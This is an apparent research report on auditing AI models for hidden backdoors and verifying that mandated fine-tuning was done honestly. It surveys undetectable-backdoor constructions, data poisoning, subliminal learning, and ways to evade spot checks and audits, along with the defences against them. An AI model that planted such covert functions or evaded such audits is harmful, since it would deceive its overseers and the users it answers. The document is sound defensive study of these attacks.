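IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, announced a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to find out whether anyone could detect backdoors in finished models. It gave teams of researchers collections of models and asked them to identify which had been sabotaged. In one of the programme's examples, described in *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026), a backdoor might make a system mistake a soldier for a civilian whenever the soldier wears a certain insignia.

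*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches used by the programme's teams. Looking for statistical anomalies in the weights was fast and worked best on small models when the team had other models for reference, but it was much less effective on large models. Working backwards to the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, but it needed far more computing power. Methods that worked on image recognition often failed on language and took considerable effort to adapt.

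Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Microsoft published its scanner less than two weeks after the date on their report. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner only on triggers that are fixed strings, so its results don't rebut that assessment for triggers made of abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, which account for much of IARPA's concern.

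The teams also found "natural Trojans", exploitable triggers that nobody planted. For example, if most photographs of cows show them on grass, a model may learn to recognise the grass instead of the cow. A verifier who finds a trigger therefore cannot conclude that somebody planted it. Here too, a reference model can help distinguish accidental triggers from planted ones.

Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains. After a mandated change, the developer can avoid this problem because it still has the original model. If an audit finds a backdoor, the developer can discard the changed model and redo the change on the original with examples of known origin.

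### Planted behaviours and a state's work

Nearly all these success rates come from behaviours that researchers planted, often by methods they had published. A verifier needs to know how well the same audits would work against an intelligence agency, and there are reasons to expect worse results. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces, which may make their models easier to audit than ones whose bad behaviour developed more diffusely. Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could make a secret loyalty more reliable than theirs. An agency may also know methods that the public doesn't, as the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis before the public did.

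But professionals also work under constraints that researchers don't face. A covert function in a mandated change has to fit into the developer's training process, survive later updates, and work with real users, whose wording nobody controls. If the developer is honest, it also has to go unnoticed by the staff who handle the data. *AuditBench* could train its models specifically to resist questioning, which a government that supplies only 500 examples might struggle to do. Outsiders can also sometimes find the flaws in an agency's work, as they did with both Dual EC and the Clipper chip.

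The few cases that researchers did not plant don't settle whether auditors can find hidden loyalties. In July 2025, outsiders noticed that xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Because this behaviour was visible to them, the case is weak evidence of how well they would detect something designed to stay hidden. xAI described the behaviour as unintended, and detecting it did not establish whether anyone had wanted it.

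A method's failures are therefore more informative than its successes. Auditors who can't find a loyalty that two researchers planted in a small model have little reason to expect success against a state, while finding it only meets a minimum standard. The difference between the 51 and 22 per cent success rates in *AuditBench* came from how the same researchers planted the same 14 behaviours, so a success rate doesn't carry over reliably even from one planted set to another.

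A verifier can at least measure the auditors on the case at hand. It could plant several covert functions of the kind it fears in copies of the original model, add some honest reference models, and give them all to the auditors together with the changed model, without saying which is which. This gives a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f. If p is the probability of a covert function before the audit, then the probability that remains after a clean result is:

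p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the prior probability that the model has a covert function, p, is 10 per cent, and the auditors' false-positive rate, f, is also 10 per cent. If the auditors find 80 per cent of covert functions, a clean result reduces the probability to about 2.4 per cent. If they find 80 per cent of the functions planted to test them but only 20 per cent of those a state has hidden, a clean result reduces it only from 10 per cent to about 9 per cent.

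## Backdoors that no examination can find

An audit that finds nothing lowers the probability of a backdoor only if the audit flags models with backdoors more often than models without them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that for some kinds of model, no practical test can tell the two apart noticeably better than chance, even if the examiner has all the weights.

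"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications. But the company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants who want their loans approved.

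### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one that also produces a secret key. A test A examines a model and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, this difference is negligible:

| Pr[A(backdoored model) = 1] − Pr[A(honest model) = 1] |

The two probabilities are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and 1 over any higher power of n. A backdoor can be undetectable with black-box access, or even with white-box access, which here includes the training data.

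Unlike an experiment with existing scanners, the definition covers tests that nobody has invented yet. But the proofs rest on unproved assumptions about which problems computers can't solve efficiently. They also describe what happens as n grows, so they don't by themselves establish how large a particular model must be to hide a backdoor.

### A hidden signature check

The black-box result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key signs a message by computing a string from the message and the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but can't feasibly produce a valid one for a new message without the secret key.

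The dishonest trainer adds such a check to the model, which then tests whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. The model answers as usual unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives whatever answer the trainer wants. In the address case, the trainer could sign a request for a judge's address, append the signature as a string of odd characters, and receive the address.

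An examiner would have to forge a signature to see any difference. The theorem therefore assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A verifier who found a signed request in the logs could resend it to confirm the backdoor, but couldn't use that signature to unlock another name.

The construction doesn't hide the check from someone who reads the weights, so they might find it even though they couldn't trigger it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues built similar backdoors into language models. No efficient method can trigger these backdoors, even with the weights, but they are not fully undetectable.

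Further training might not remove the check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that a trainer can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, leaves it unchanged. A small change to any single weight doesn't affect the rewritten network's output, so the algorithm makes no adjustments. A verifier with the weights would probably notice this, because further training changes an ordinary chatbot.

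### Tampering only with the random numbers

For a narrower class of models, the same paper proves that even the weights and training data don't help. One example is a method called random Fourier features. It turns an input x, which is a list of numbers, into many random waves and learns how much weight to give each:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ·x means multiplying the lists gᵢ and x entry by entry and adding the results. The trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a normal distribution and also draws each bᵢ at random. These values stay fixed, and training sets only the weights wᵢ.

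A dishonest trainer first picks a secret list k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then shifts every wave by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the answer does too. This works whatever the values of wᵢ, so the trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random number generator. The change to the input can be small because most entries of k are zero.

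Anyone who knew k could confirm the backdoor at once, because the fractional parts of gᵢ·k would all be near 0.5 instead of spread between 0 and 1, as they would be if the numbers had been generated honestly. To an examiner without k, the numbers look random either way, as with the points in Dual EC.

The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently solve continuous learning with errors (CLWE), the problem of distinguishing such numbers from honestly chosen ones. This assumption holds if at least one of two problems about lattices is too hard for quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in many dimensions. One problem is to estimate the length of the lattice's shortest vector, and the other is to find a full set of short vectors pointing in independent directions. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) also links the difficulty of CLWE to that of ordinary learning with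 errors, which underlies much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers.

Anthropic's lattice results of November 2026 don't appear to weaken this assumption. They include a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that this structure makes cryptography more efficient. The assumption concerns arbitrary lattices, which need not have that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic reported no better quantum attack on unstructured systems, and some of its other findings strengthen the theoretical foundation of those systems.

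Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The trainer makes the random weights vary more along a secret direction that involves only a few of the input numbers. Detecting that direction is the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if the planted clique conjecture is true. The conjecture can be illustrated with n people, any two of whom know each other with probability one half. If someone secretly introduces the members of a small group to one another, no efficient method is supposed to be able to detect this when the group is much smaller than √n. Eggen and colleagues note that this guarantee is somewhat weaker, because the examiner's advantage tends to zero but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

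Even when an examiner can't tell whether anyone holds the key to a backdoor, the key may give its holder no real advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the construction with waves, someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than those made with the key.

### How far the proofs reach

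These white-box proofs cover networks whose first layer is set at random and never changed. A chatbot has many layers, and training adjusts them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in a network's random starting values could survive ordinary training. Four later papers extend the result.

The backdoor in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) works with any training method, as long as the developer then obfuscates the model, scrambling it so that it behaves as before but reveals nothing useful about how it works. The paper extends the idea to language models by hiding the trigger in ordinary-looking text. The proof needs one-way functions and a very strong form of obfuscation that is still far from practical. It also compares the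 backdoored model with an honest model that the developer has also obfuscated. A verifier could object to the obfuscation itself, since ordinary fine-tuning doesn't require it.

Bogdanov and colleagues show how to plant a backdoor in deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. Adding a secret key to any input then gives a different input with nearly the same output. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could hardly tell such a model from one without a backdoor, because both contain such pairs of inputs. As with Dual EC, the backdoor consists of someone knowing the secret. The difference between the two kinds of model is about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. If the layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, that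 is 0.1, so an examiner shown one model or the other at random would guess right at most about 55 per cent of the time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find pairs whose outputs are nearly as close.

The other two papers concern image classifiers. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor in a classifier that someone else has trained, and prove it undetectable if sparse PCA is hard. But they compare the backdoored classifier with a copy of the original with random noise added, not with the original itself. A verifier who held the original could subtract it and see the noise, which the declared training would not explain. Eggen and colleagues criticise this comparison. They only conjecture that their own backdoor is undetectable, and limit their study to cases where the examiner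 has no clean model.

None of these proofs covers a large language model that a developer has changed by ordinary fine-tuning. Finding every backdoor in such a model may still be impossible, but nobody has proved it. If their assumptions hold, the proofs do show that no efficient test can work on every kind of model. A verifier with only query access can't rule out a signature check in any model, however many requests it sends.

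The constructions require control over the weights or the random numbers, which a dishonest developer has but a government that only supplied 500 of the 5,000 training examples does not. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think that a backdoor planted through training data could probably be detected with white-box access, because statistical methods can pick up its traces.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

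Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender could remove a backdoor without detecting it, and they compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

They start from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, then asks it to add the two results, which cancels out the u. All three calls are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer therefore makes an error very unlikely, even though the user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong.

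A similar method works on a model if the correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The attacker may control the answer to one input, x*, but can't corrupt the answers to most ordinary inputs without failing an accuracy test. The defender picks two random inputs on a straight line with x*, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from its answers to estimate the correct answer at x*. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. The defender has to choose the two inputs so that each, taken alone, is as random as an ordinary input.

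The paper calls the result canonical, meaning that it is essentially what the defender would have got from a clean model chosen without reference to the suspect one. The guarantee holds against any backdoor, including undetectable ones, and the defender needs only query access. But the model must be accurate on average, which the defender can measure, and the correct answers must follow a simple pattern. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials and a class that includes shallow decision trees.

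The method also loses accuracy. In the basic linear version with n input numbers, the suspect model's usual error must be about 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, or 20,000 times smaller with 1,000 input numbers. For polynomials of degree d, the error grows by a factor of roughly (nd²)ᵈ. With 1,000 input numbers and degree 2, that factor is about 16 million, ignoring constant factors.

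Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already suggested a simpler defence: run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises a backdoor if the noise is much larger than the change that activates it. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor that needs a larger change, and too much noise makes the model useless.

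### A game between attacker and defender

Another way round the impossibility results is to look for the trigger when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses an original function f and the distribution from which inputs come.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
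3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must give a different answer from f at x* but may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/V. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every pattern of yes and no answers.

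A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to defend against in this game, although it is harder to find by testing. The defender runs the received function on random inputs and fits a new function from the same class to the outputs. If the altered inputs are rare, the sample probably contains none, so the new function predicts f's output on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if most predictions differ from the received function's output on that input. If ε is one in a million and V is 100, the defender wins at least 99.8 per cent of the time with samples of about 200,000 inputs and enough repetitions.

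Fitting the new function could take impractically long, but a defender with limited computing power can still win if ε is small enough and an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. An even faster defence works for small decision trees with evenly distributed inputs. A path of ten yes-or-no questions covers one input in 1,024, so an attacker who changed the answer at its end would affect too many inputs. A backdoor therefore generally needs an unusually long path, and the defender only has to check the path's length.

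If one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for the class of all reasonably small programs, because the attacker can scramble the program so that the defender can't see which input it treats specially. The results showing that defence is possible also assume that the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could easily insert an undetectable backdoor, and someone who plants a secret phrase in a chatbot does choose the trigger.

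### Drawing the random numbers in public

The white-box backdoors that tamper only with random numbers require the trainer to choose those numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues list three ways to prevent this: the verifier can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together. In a simple version of joint generation, each server commits to a secret number, then all the servers reveal their numbers and add them up, wrapping around to zero when the total reaches a fixed limit. If every server reveals its number, the total is random as long as at least one server is honest.

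The developer should commit to the original model, the examples, the code and the settings before the draw. If it knew the result first, it could adjust the data to suit it. If it could word each of 50 examples in either of two harmless ways, it would have 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, versions of the dataset to choose from. There should also be a public record of every draw, so that the developer can't discard one it dislikes.

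A fixed procedure then uses the result of the public draw to make every random choice in the training. In fine-tuning, these choices include the order of the examples and, in some common methods, the starting values of small matrices that the developer adds to the model. No theorem shows that someone could hide a backdoor in those choices, but a public draw takes little effort.

A draw doesn't prove that the developer used the result. The developer could also write a signature check into the weights afterwards, so the verifier needs evidence about the training run too. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that proving a computation takes much more work than doing it. They also consider the problem much harder if the customer relies on the trainer for expertise as well as computing power. Fine-tuning on declared examples with declared settings mostly takes computing power rather than expertise,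 though somebody still has to choose the examples.

### Which defences suit the address order

Suppose the verifier has the 5,000 examples and the weights of both the original model M₀ and the changed model M₁. The correction method of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues won't help, because the right reply to a request isn't a simple function of its words. Adding noise offers no guarantee either, because a trigger phrase can be as long as the attacker likes.

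The paper also mentions a cruder defence: ignore the suspect model and train a new one. This is usually too expensive, but here the verifier has to repeat only the fine-tuning. Training this reference model, M_R, does not use M₁, so if the developer released M_R instead, the public would be safe from any backdoor in M₁'s weights, even one that no examination could find. A backdoor in M₀ or in the examples would remain. The public would also have to trust whoever made M_R, so the random choices should come from a public draw to make the run easier for others to repeat.

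The verifier has another advantage over the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game. The defender has to guess what the original function would have output, but the verifier can run M_R on the same request and compare the answers. If a secret phrase made M₁ disclose a judge's address, M_R would normally refuse, and the system could hold back the answer. This works even if the attacker chose the phrase. Running both models roughly doubles the computation, and they would sometimes disagree even if M₁ had no backdoor, so somebody would have to decide which disagreements matter. If M_R is good enough to check M₁, it would be simpler to release M_R, but a developer that refused to do so could still let the verifier run this comparison on a sample of logged requests.

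A public draw of random numbers has to happen before training. A verifier who arrives after the developer has finished M₁ can't reconstruct how the developer chose its random numbers, and would have to ask for a new training run.

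## Checking the training data, the training run and the model in use

If the developer agrees to run the fine-tuning again, the verifier can collect evidence at every stage, not just examine the finished model. The developer would have to prove that it started from the original model, trained it on the declared examples with the declared code and random numbers, and deployed the resulting model. Strong enough evidence of this would rule out even a backdoor that no examination of the weights could find, if planting it required departing from the declared procedure.

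### A chain of hashes

Hashes can link these stages, because nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. If the developer publishes the hash of a model's weights, anyone who later sees the weights can check that they are the ones the developer hashed.

A plain hash can reveal the contents of a predictable file, because an outsider can hash every likely version and compare the results. To commit to a list of protected names, the developer therefore adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and keeps that number secret.

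For the address order, the chain would look like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes commitments to the original weights, the 5,000 examples, the code and the settings.
2. A public draw produces the seed, the number from which the program derives all its random choices. This stops the developer from tampering with the randomness.
3. The developer trains the model and publishes a commitment to the final weights.
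4. It provides evidence that the run used exactly the inputs from the first two steps.
5. It provides evidence that the model answering users has the final weights.

The first three steps take minutes of computing beyond the training itself. Most of the difficulty is in the last two.

A dishonest developer could also cheat before the chain begins, by training a covert function into the model and declaring the result the original. Every later check would pass. Developers could prevent this suspicion by committing to each model when they release it, before anyone orders a change. If a developer did not do this, the verifier can test whether the declared original would plausibly have produced the answers that users saved before the order.

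The developer can also build a Merkle tree by hashing each example, then hashing the hashes in pairs repeatedly until one remains. Reducing 5,000 hashes to one takes 13 rounds of pairing, so the developer can prove that a particular example belongs to the dataset by revealing 13 other hashes, one from each round. A victims' charity that contributed examples could confirm that the developer had included them, without seeing the rest.

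### What the examples can reveal

A careful reader of all 5,000 examples should notice meaningless strings, wrong answers and requests unrelated to addresses. Other patterns show up only when the verifier sorts and counts the examples. Suppose 40 of the government's 500 examples concern party donors, 20 from each side, and the answers protect 18 of the ruling party's donors but only 9 of the opposition's. Each refusal looks normal by itself, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The verifier would find the gap only by thinking to sort the examples by party.

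AI models can read much faster, but they aren't naturally good at predicting what data will do to a model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured whether each of 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, became clearly more common. They asked forecasters to predict the results from the data. The score is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case where misbehaviour increased than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when they read 100 examples and gave a probability.

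A more structured method scored 0.80. An AI agent searched the dataset and reported anything that might corrupt the model, and a second step rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A statistical formula combined these ratings with how common the misbehaviour usually was and how prone the model already was to it. The method classified about 70 per cent of cases correctly when half of them were positive. Only about 22 per cent of cases in the original test set were positive, so if the method is equally accurate on positive and negative cases, about 60 per cent of its warnings there would be false alarms.

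That is still good enough to help a verifier decide, before anyone trains the model, which side effects to test first. But the 16 kinds of misbehaviour are general and don't include a preference for one party's donors. The researchers also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match what it does in conversation.

Some training data carries traits that no reader could see. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a trait to another through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned only on those numbers, sometimes began to favour cats, although nothing in its training data mentioned them. Cloud's team found that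 the two models had to share starting weights. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the existing weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them.

Two papers from late 2026 give further reasons not to rely on screening. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) warn in *Homeopathic Learning* that auditing one part of the training data by itself can miss an effect that depends on the rest. The verifier should therefore review the government's 500 examples together with the other 4,500.

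Planting a backdoor doesn't require poisoning a fixed share of the training data either. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant, even though the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

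This makes small samples unreliable for large datasets. Suppose 25 planted examples are enough. A verifier who reads a random 500 of the 5,000 examples has about a 93 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 25. If the developer mixes in 495,000 ordinary conversations and the verifier still reads only 500 examples, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. The verifier may also read a planted example without recognising it. The verifier should read everything the government supplied, however much other data surrounds it.

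The developer could also limit what the supplied data can carry by discarding the government's answers and writing its own, using one fixed sentence for every refusal. The government would contribute only the requests and a yes-or-no label for each. Fine-tuning normally teaches a model to produce the answers and not the requests, so this would leave much less room for a hidden trait. The refusals would be stiffer, though, and the data could still contain a trigger in the requests or a slant in the labels.

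### Repeating the run exactly

The verifier can repeat the training run to check whether the developer used exactly these examples. An exact repeat should produce the same weights, and therefore the same hash, whereas a reference model only needs to resemble the developer's model.

The obstacle is rounding, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same after adding the second 0.4, so the total is 100. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train AI models keep more digits, but they divide each sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU divide it differently, so their results can differ slightly. These differences grow because every training step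 builds on the one before.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) found that three types of Nvidia GPU produced different models even with the same software, seed and deterministic settings. Deterministic settings can make results repeatable on one type of GPU, so the simplest solution is for the verifier to use the same type as the developer.

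For cases where that isn't possible, they devised a way to get the same results from different types of GPU. The developer and the verifier both calculate with extra digits and round after each operation, which removes most discrepancies. Occasionally their results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, so one GPU rounds up and the other down. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded whenever a result was close to a boundary, and the verifier rounds the same way. With this method, the three GPU types produced identical weights for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, and for an image model with 23 million.

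Their scheme also settles disputes between the developer and a verifier. Each saves the weights at regular intervals and puts hashes of them into a Merkle tree. If the final hashes differ, they compare hashes further down the tree until they find the first interval where their weights diverge. With 5,000 checkpoints, this takes 13 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only that interval of training to see who is right. This prevents the verifier from making accusations without evidence and the developer from dismissing well-founded ones.

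Repeating a small fine-tuning run takes little compute, and a verifier who does so doesn't have to trust the developer's hardware. If several verifiers can repeat the run, the public doesn't have to rely on any single one. But each verifier needs the original weights and the training examples, which the developer may refuse to share. In the address case, the examples also contain private information.

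### Spot checks and planted markers

Repeating only some of the training steps would take less computation. In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a method called proof-of-learning, in which the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records the data and settings used in between. A checker picks some of these intervals, repeats the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and compares the result with the weights saved at the end.

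Because of rounding, the verifier has to accept small differences, and it is hard to decide where to set the limit. *vTune*, by Zhang, Pal and colleagues, reports that other researchers, and later some of the method's inventors, found attacks that exploit this tolerance. For example, someone could in principle spread a forbidden change over thousands of steps, each within the limit. Exact repetition would remove the need for this tolerance, but spot checks can still miss tampering. If the developer slipped undeclared examples into 25 of 5,000 steps, a verifier who repeated 50 steps at random would have only about a 22 per cent chance of repeating any of the 25.

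*PoTS* (2025) checks training steps to detect backdoors in language models, and reports that examining only the last layer or layers is enough. That would save a lot of work, but a developer who knew which layers the verifier examined might try to confine the tampering to other layers.

Zhang and colleagues used a different method, for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and want to check that it did. The customer adds a few marked examples to the training data, each with an unusual phrase in the request and another at the start of the answer. After the training, the customer sends the model requests containing the first phrase and checks whether the answers begin with the second. In the researchers' tests, the marked examples made up less than 1 per cent of the data, and a model that had never seen them had around a 10⁻⁴⁰ chance of passing. The method needs only query access,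 and they used it on models as large as GPT-4.

For the address order, 25 marked examples could show that the developer had used the declared data, but not whether it had also used other data. vTune guards against a company that does less training than it promised, whereas planting a covert function takes extra training. The markers are also a backdoor, which is harmless but would remain in the released model.

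### Zero-knowledge proofs of fine-tuning

A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer prove that it carried out a training step correctly while keeping its weights and examples secret. The developer writes the step as a very long list of equations in whole numbers and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then checks that the equations hold without seeing the values.

Much of the work is checking sums, because each entry in a matrix product is a sum of products. A procedure called sumcheck lets the verifier check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the developer sends a short polynomial that describes part of the sum, and the verifier replies with a random number. If the developer has lied, its polynomial differs from the true one. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, and the verifier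 picks from about 2²⁵⁴ numbers, so the lie will almost certainly be detected. At the end, the verifier only has to check one value against the commitments.

Until recently this was too slow for language models. In 2024 a system called Kaizen needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) then proved LoRA fine-tuning steps for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU. Creating the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds.

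*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey that shares an author with zkLoRA, reports that proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, one pass through the 5,000 address examples, one at a time, would take 10 to 20 minutes without proofs. Proving every step on one GPU would take 7 to 14 days, or 16 to 46 days if the developer had to recreate all the commitments each time. But the developer could save the weights after every step and prove many steps at once on separate GPUs. With 50 GPUs, even the slowest case would take less than a day. This is expensive but now feasible for a change of this size. Large commercial models may have far more than 13 billion weights, and nobody has shown such a proof for a model that large.

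A verifier also needs a proof for the whole run. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim to combine the proofs of all the steps into one that anyone can check in a fifth of a second. Proving each step reportedly takes 17 to 31 seconds. The paper does not state the model's size, as Xia and colleagues note in their comparison, so the method's speed can't be compared with zkLoRA's.

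The proofs cover whole-number arithmetic, while developers normally train with floating-point numbers. The developer would therefore have to fine-tune the model in a form the proofs cover, and release that version. Akgül and colleagues report that their approximations made the model about 2 to 3 per cent worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

A proof that leaves out the training takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves how well the committed model does on them. The commitment comes first because a developer who knew the questions could adapt the model to them. The researchers estimate that, for 512 tokens of text, the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.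 They calculated these totals by timing separate operations on artificial data, and did not audit a real model from start to finish.

For the address order, this would let a verifier without access to the weights choose new requests and learn the exact probability that the model will refuse each one. This would still be a behavioural test, with the usual limits. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificate is evidence about one stated property and does not guarantee a model's safety more broadly.

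### Attested hardware

Secure hardware can vouch for a training run at far less cost than a proof. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores hashes and signs statements about them. When the server starts, the TPM records a hash of each piece of software before it runs. It combines each new hash with the previous result:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

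The final value therefore depends on every component and their order, and nobody can remove an entry afterwards. The TPM signs this value with a secret key. A verifier who knows the manufacturer's public keys and the expected value can check that the server ran the approved software.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes AICert, a prototype by the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security that extends this to fine-tuning. AICert produces a signed certificate that links the hashes of the training code and data to the hash of the final weights. A verifier who has the examples can hash them and compare the result with the certificate. In 2024 AICert could use only data that was publicly available online, which would exclude the address examples. Nobody outside the project had audited it or tested how well it withstood attacks.

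Someone who extracts the signing key can sign a false statement that looks genuine, and Srivastava and colleagues point out that extracting the key from a single GPU is enough to destroy all the guarantees. AICert also ran on Microsoft's cloud with a virtual TPM, so a verifier would have to trust Microsoft too. That may be acceptable when the only suspect is the developer, but it is less acceptable when the suspect is a government with legal power over the chip maker or the cloud provider.

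Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered which checks rival states could rely on. They found that security features built into AI chips could eventually give the most detailed view of what the chips do, but that these features face unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers that one side doesn't trust. They expect that a determined state could get round the checks until researchers make substantial progress on these problems.

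| Method | Whom or what the verifier must trust | Largest model shown | Added cost | Main known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | Whoever repeats the run | 117 million weights, across different GPU types | At least one more run | GPUs round differently |
| Spot checks | Whoever repeats the chosen steps | Language models, in *PoTS* | A few repeated steps, and storage for the saved weights | Attackers can exploit the tolerance |
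| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and its software | 13 billion weights, one step at a time | About 1,000 times the step itself | Errors in the software, or in the statement it proves |
| Attested hardware | The chip maker and often the cloud provider | AICert's developers give no size | Some loss of speed | One stolen key is enough for a forgery |

Since the methods fail in different ways, a verifier can combine them. For example, the developer could run the whole job on attested hardware, and the verifier could repeat it on the same type of GPU at the developer's premises. Anyone hiding an undeclared training example would then have to both forge the attestation and interfere with the repeat run.

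### Testing which model answers users

Even if the verifier knows exactly how the developer made M₁, users see only answers from a server. British reviewers of Huawei's telecoms equipment had trouble matching the code they read to the product in use, and a chatbot's users have less information than those reviewers had.

An outsider can test statistically whether a service is running the declared model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines this as testing whether the service's answers have the same probability distribution as the declared model's. The substitutes it considers include a smaller model, a model from another family and a fine-tuned variant of the declared model, which a verifier of a mandated change has most reason to fear.

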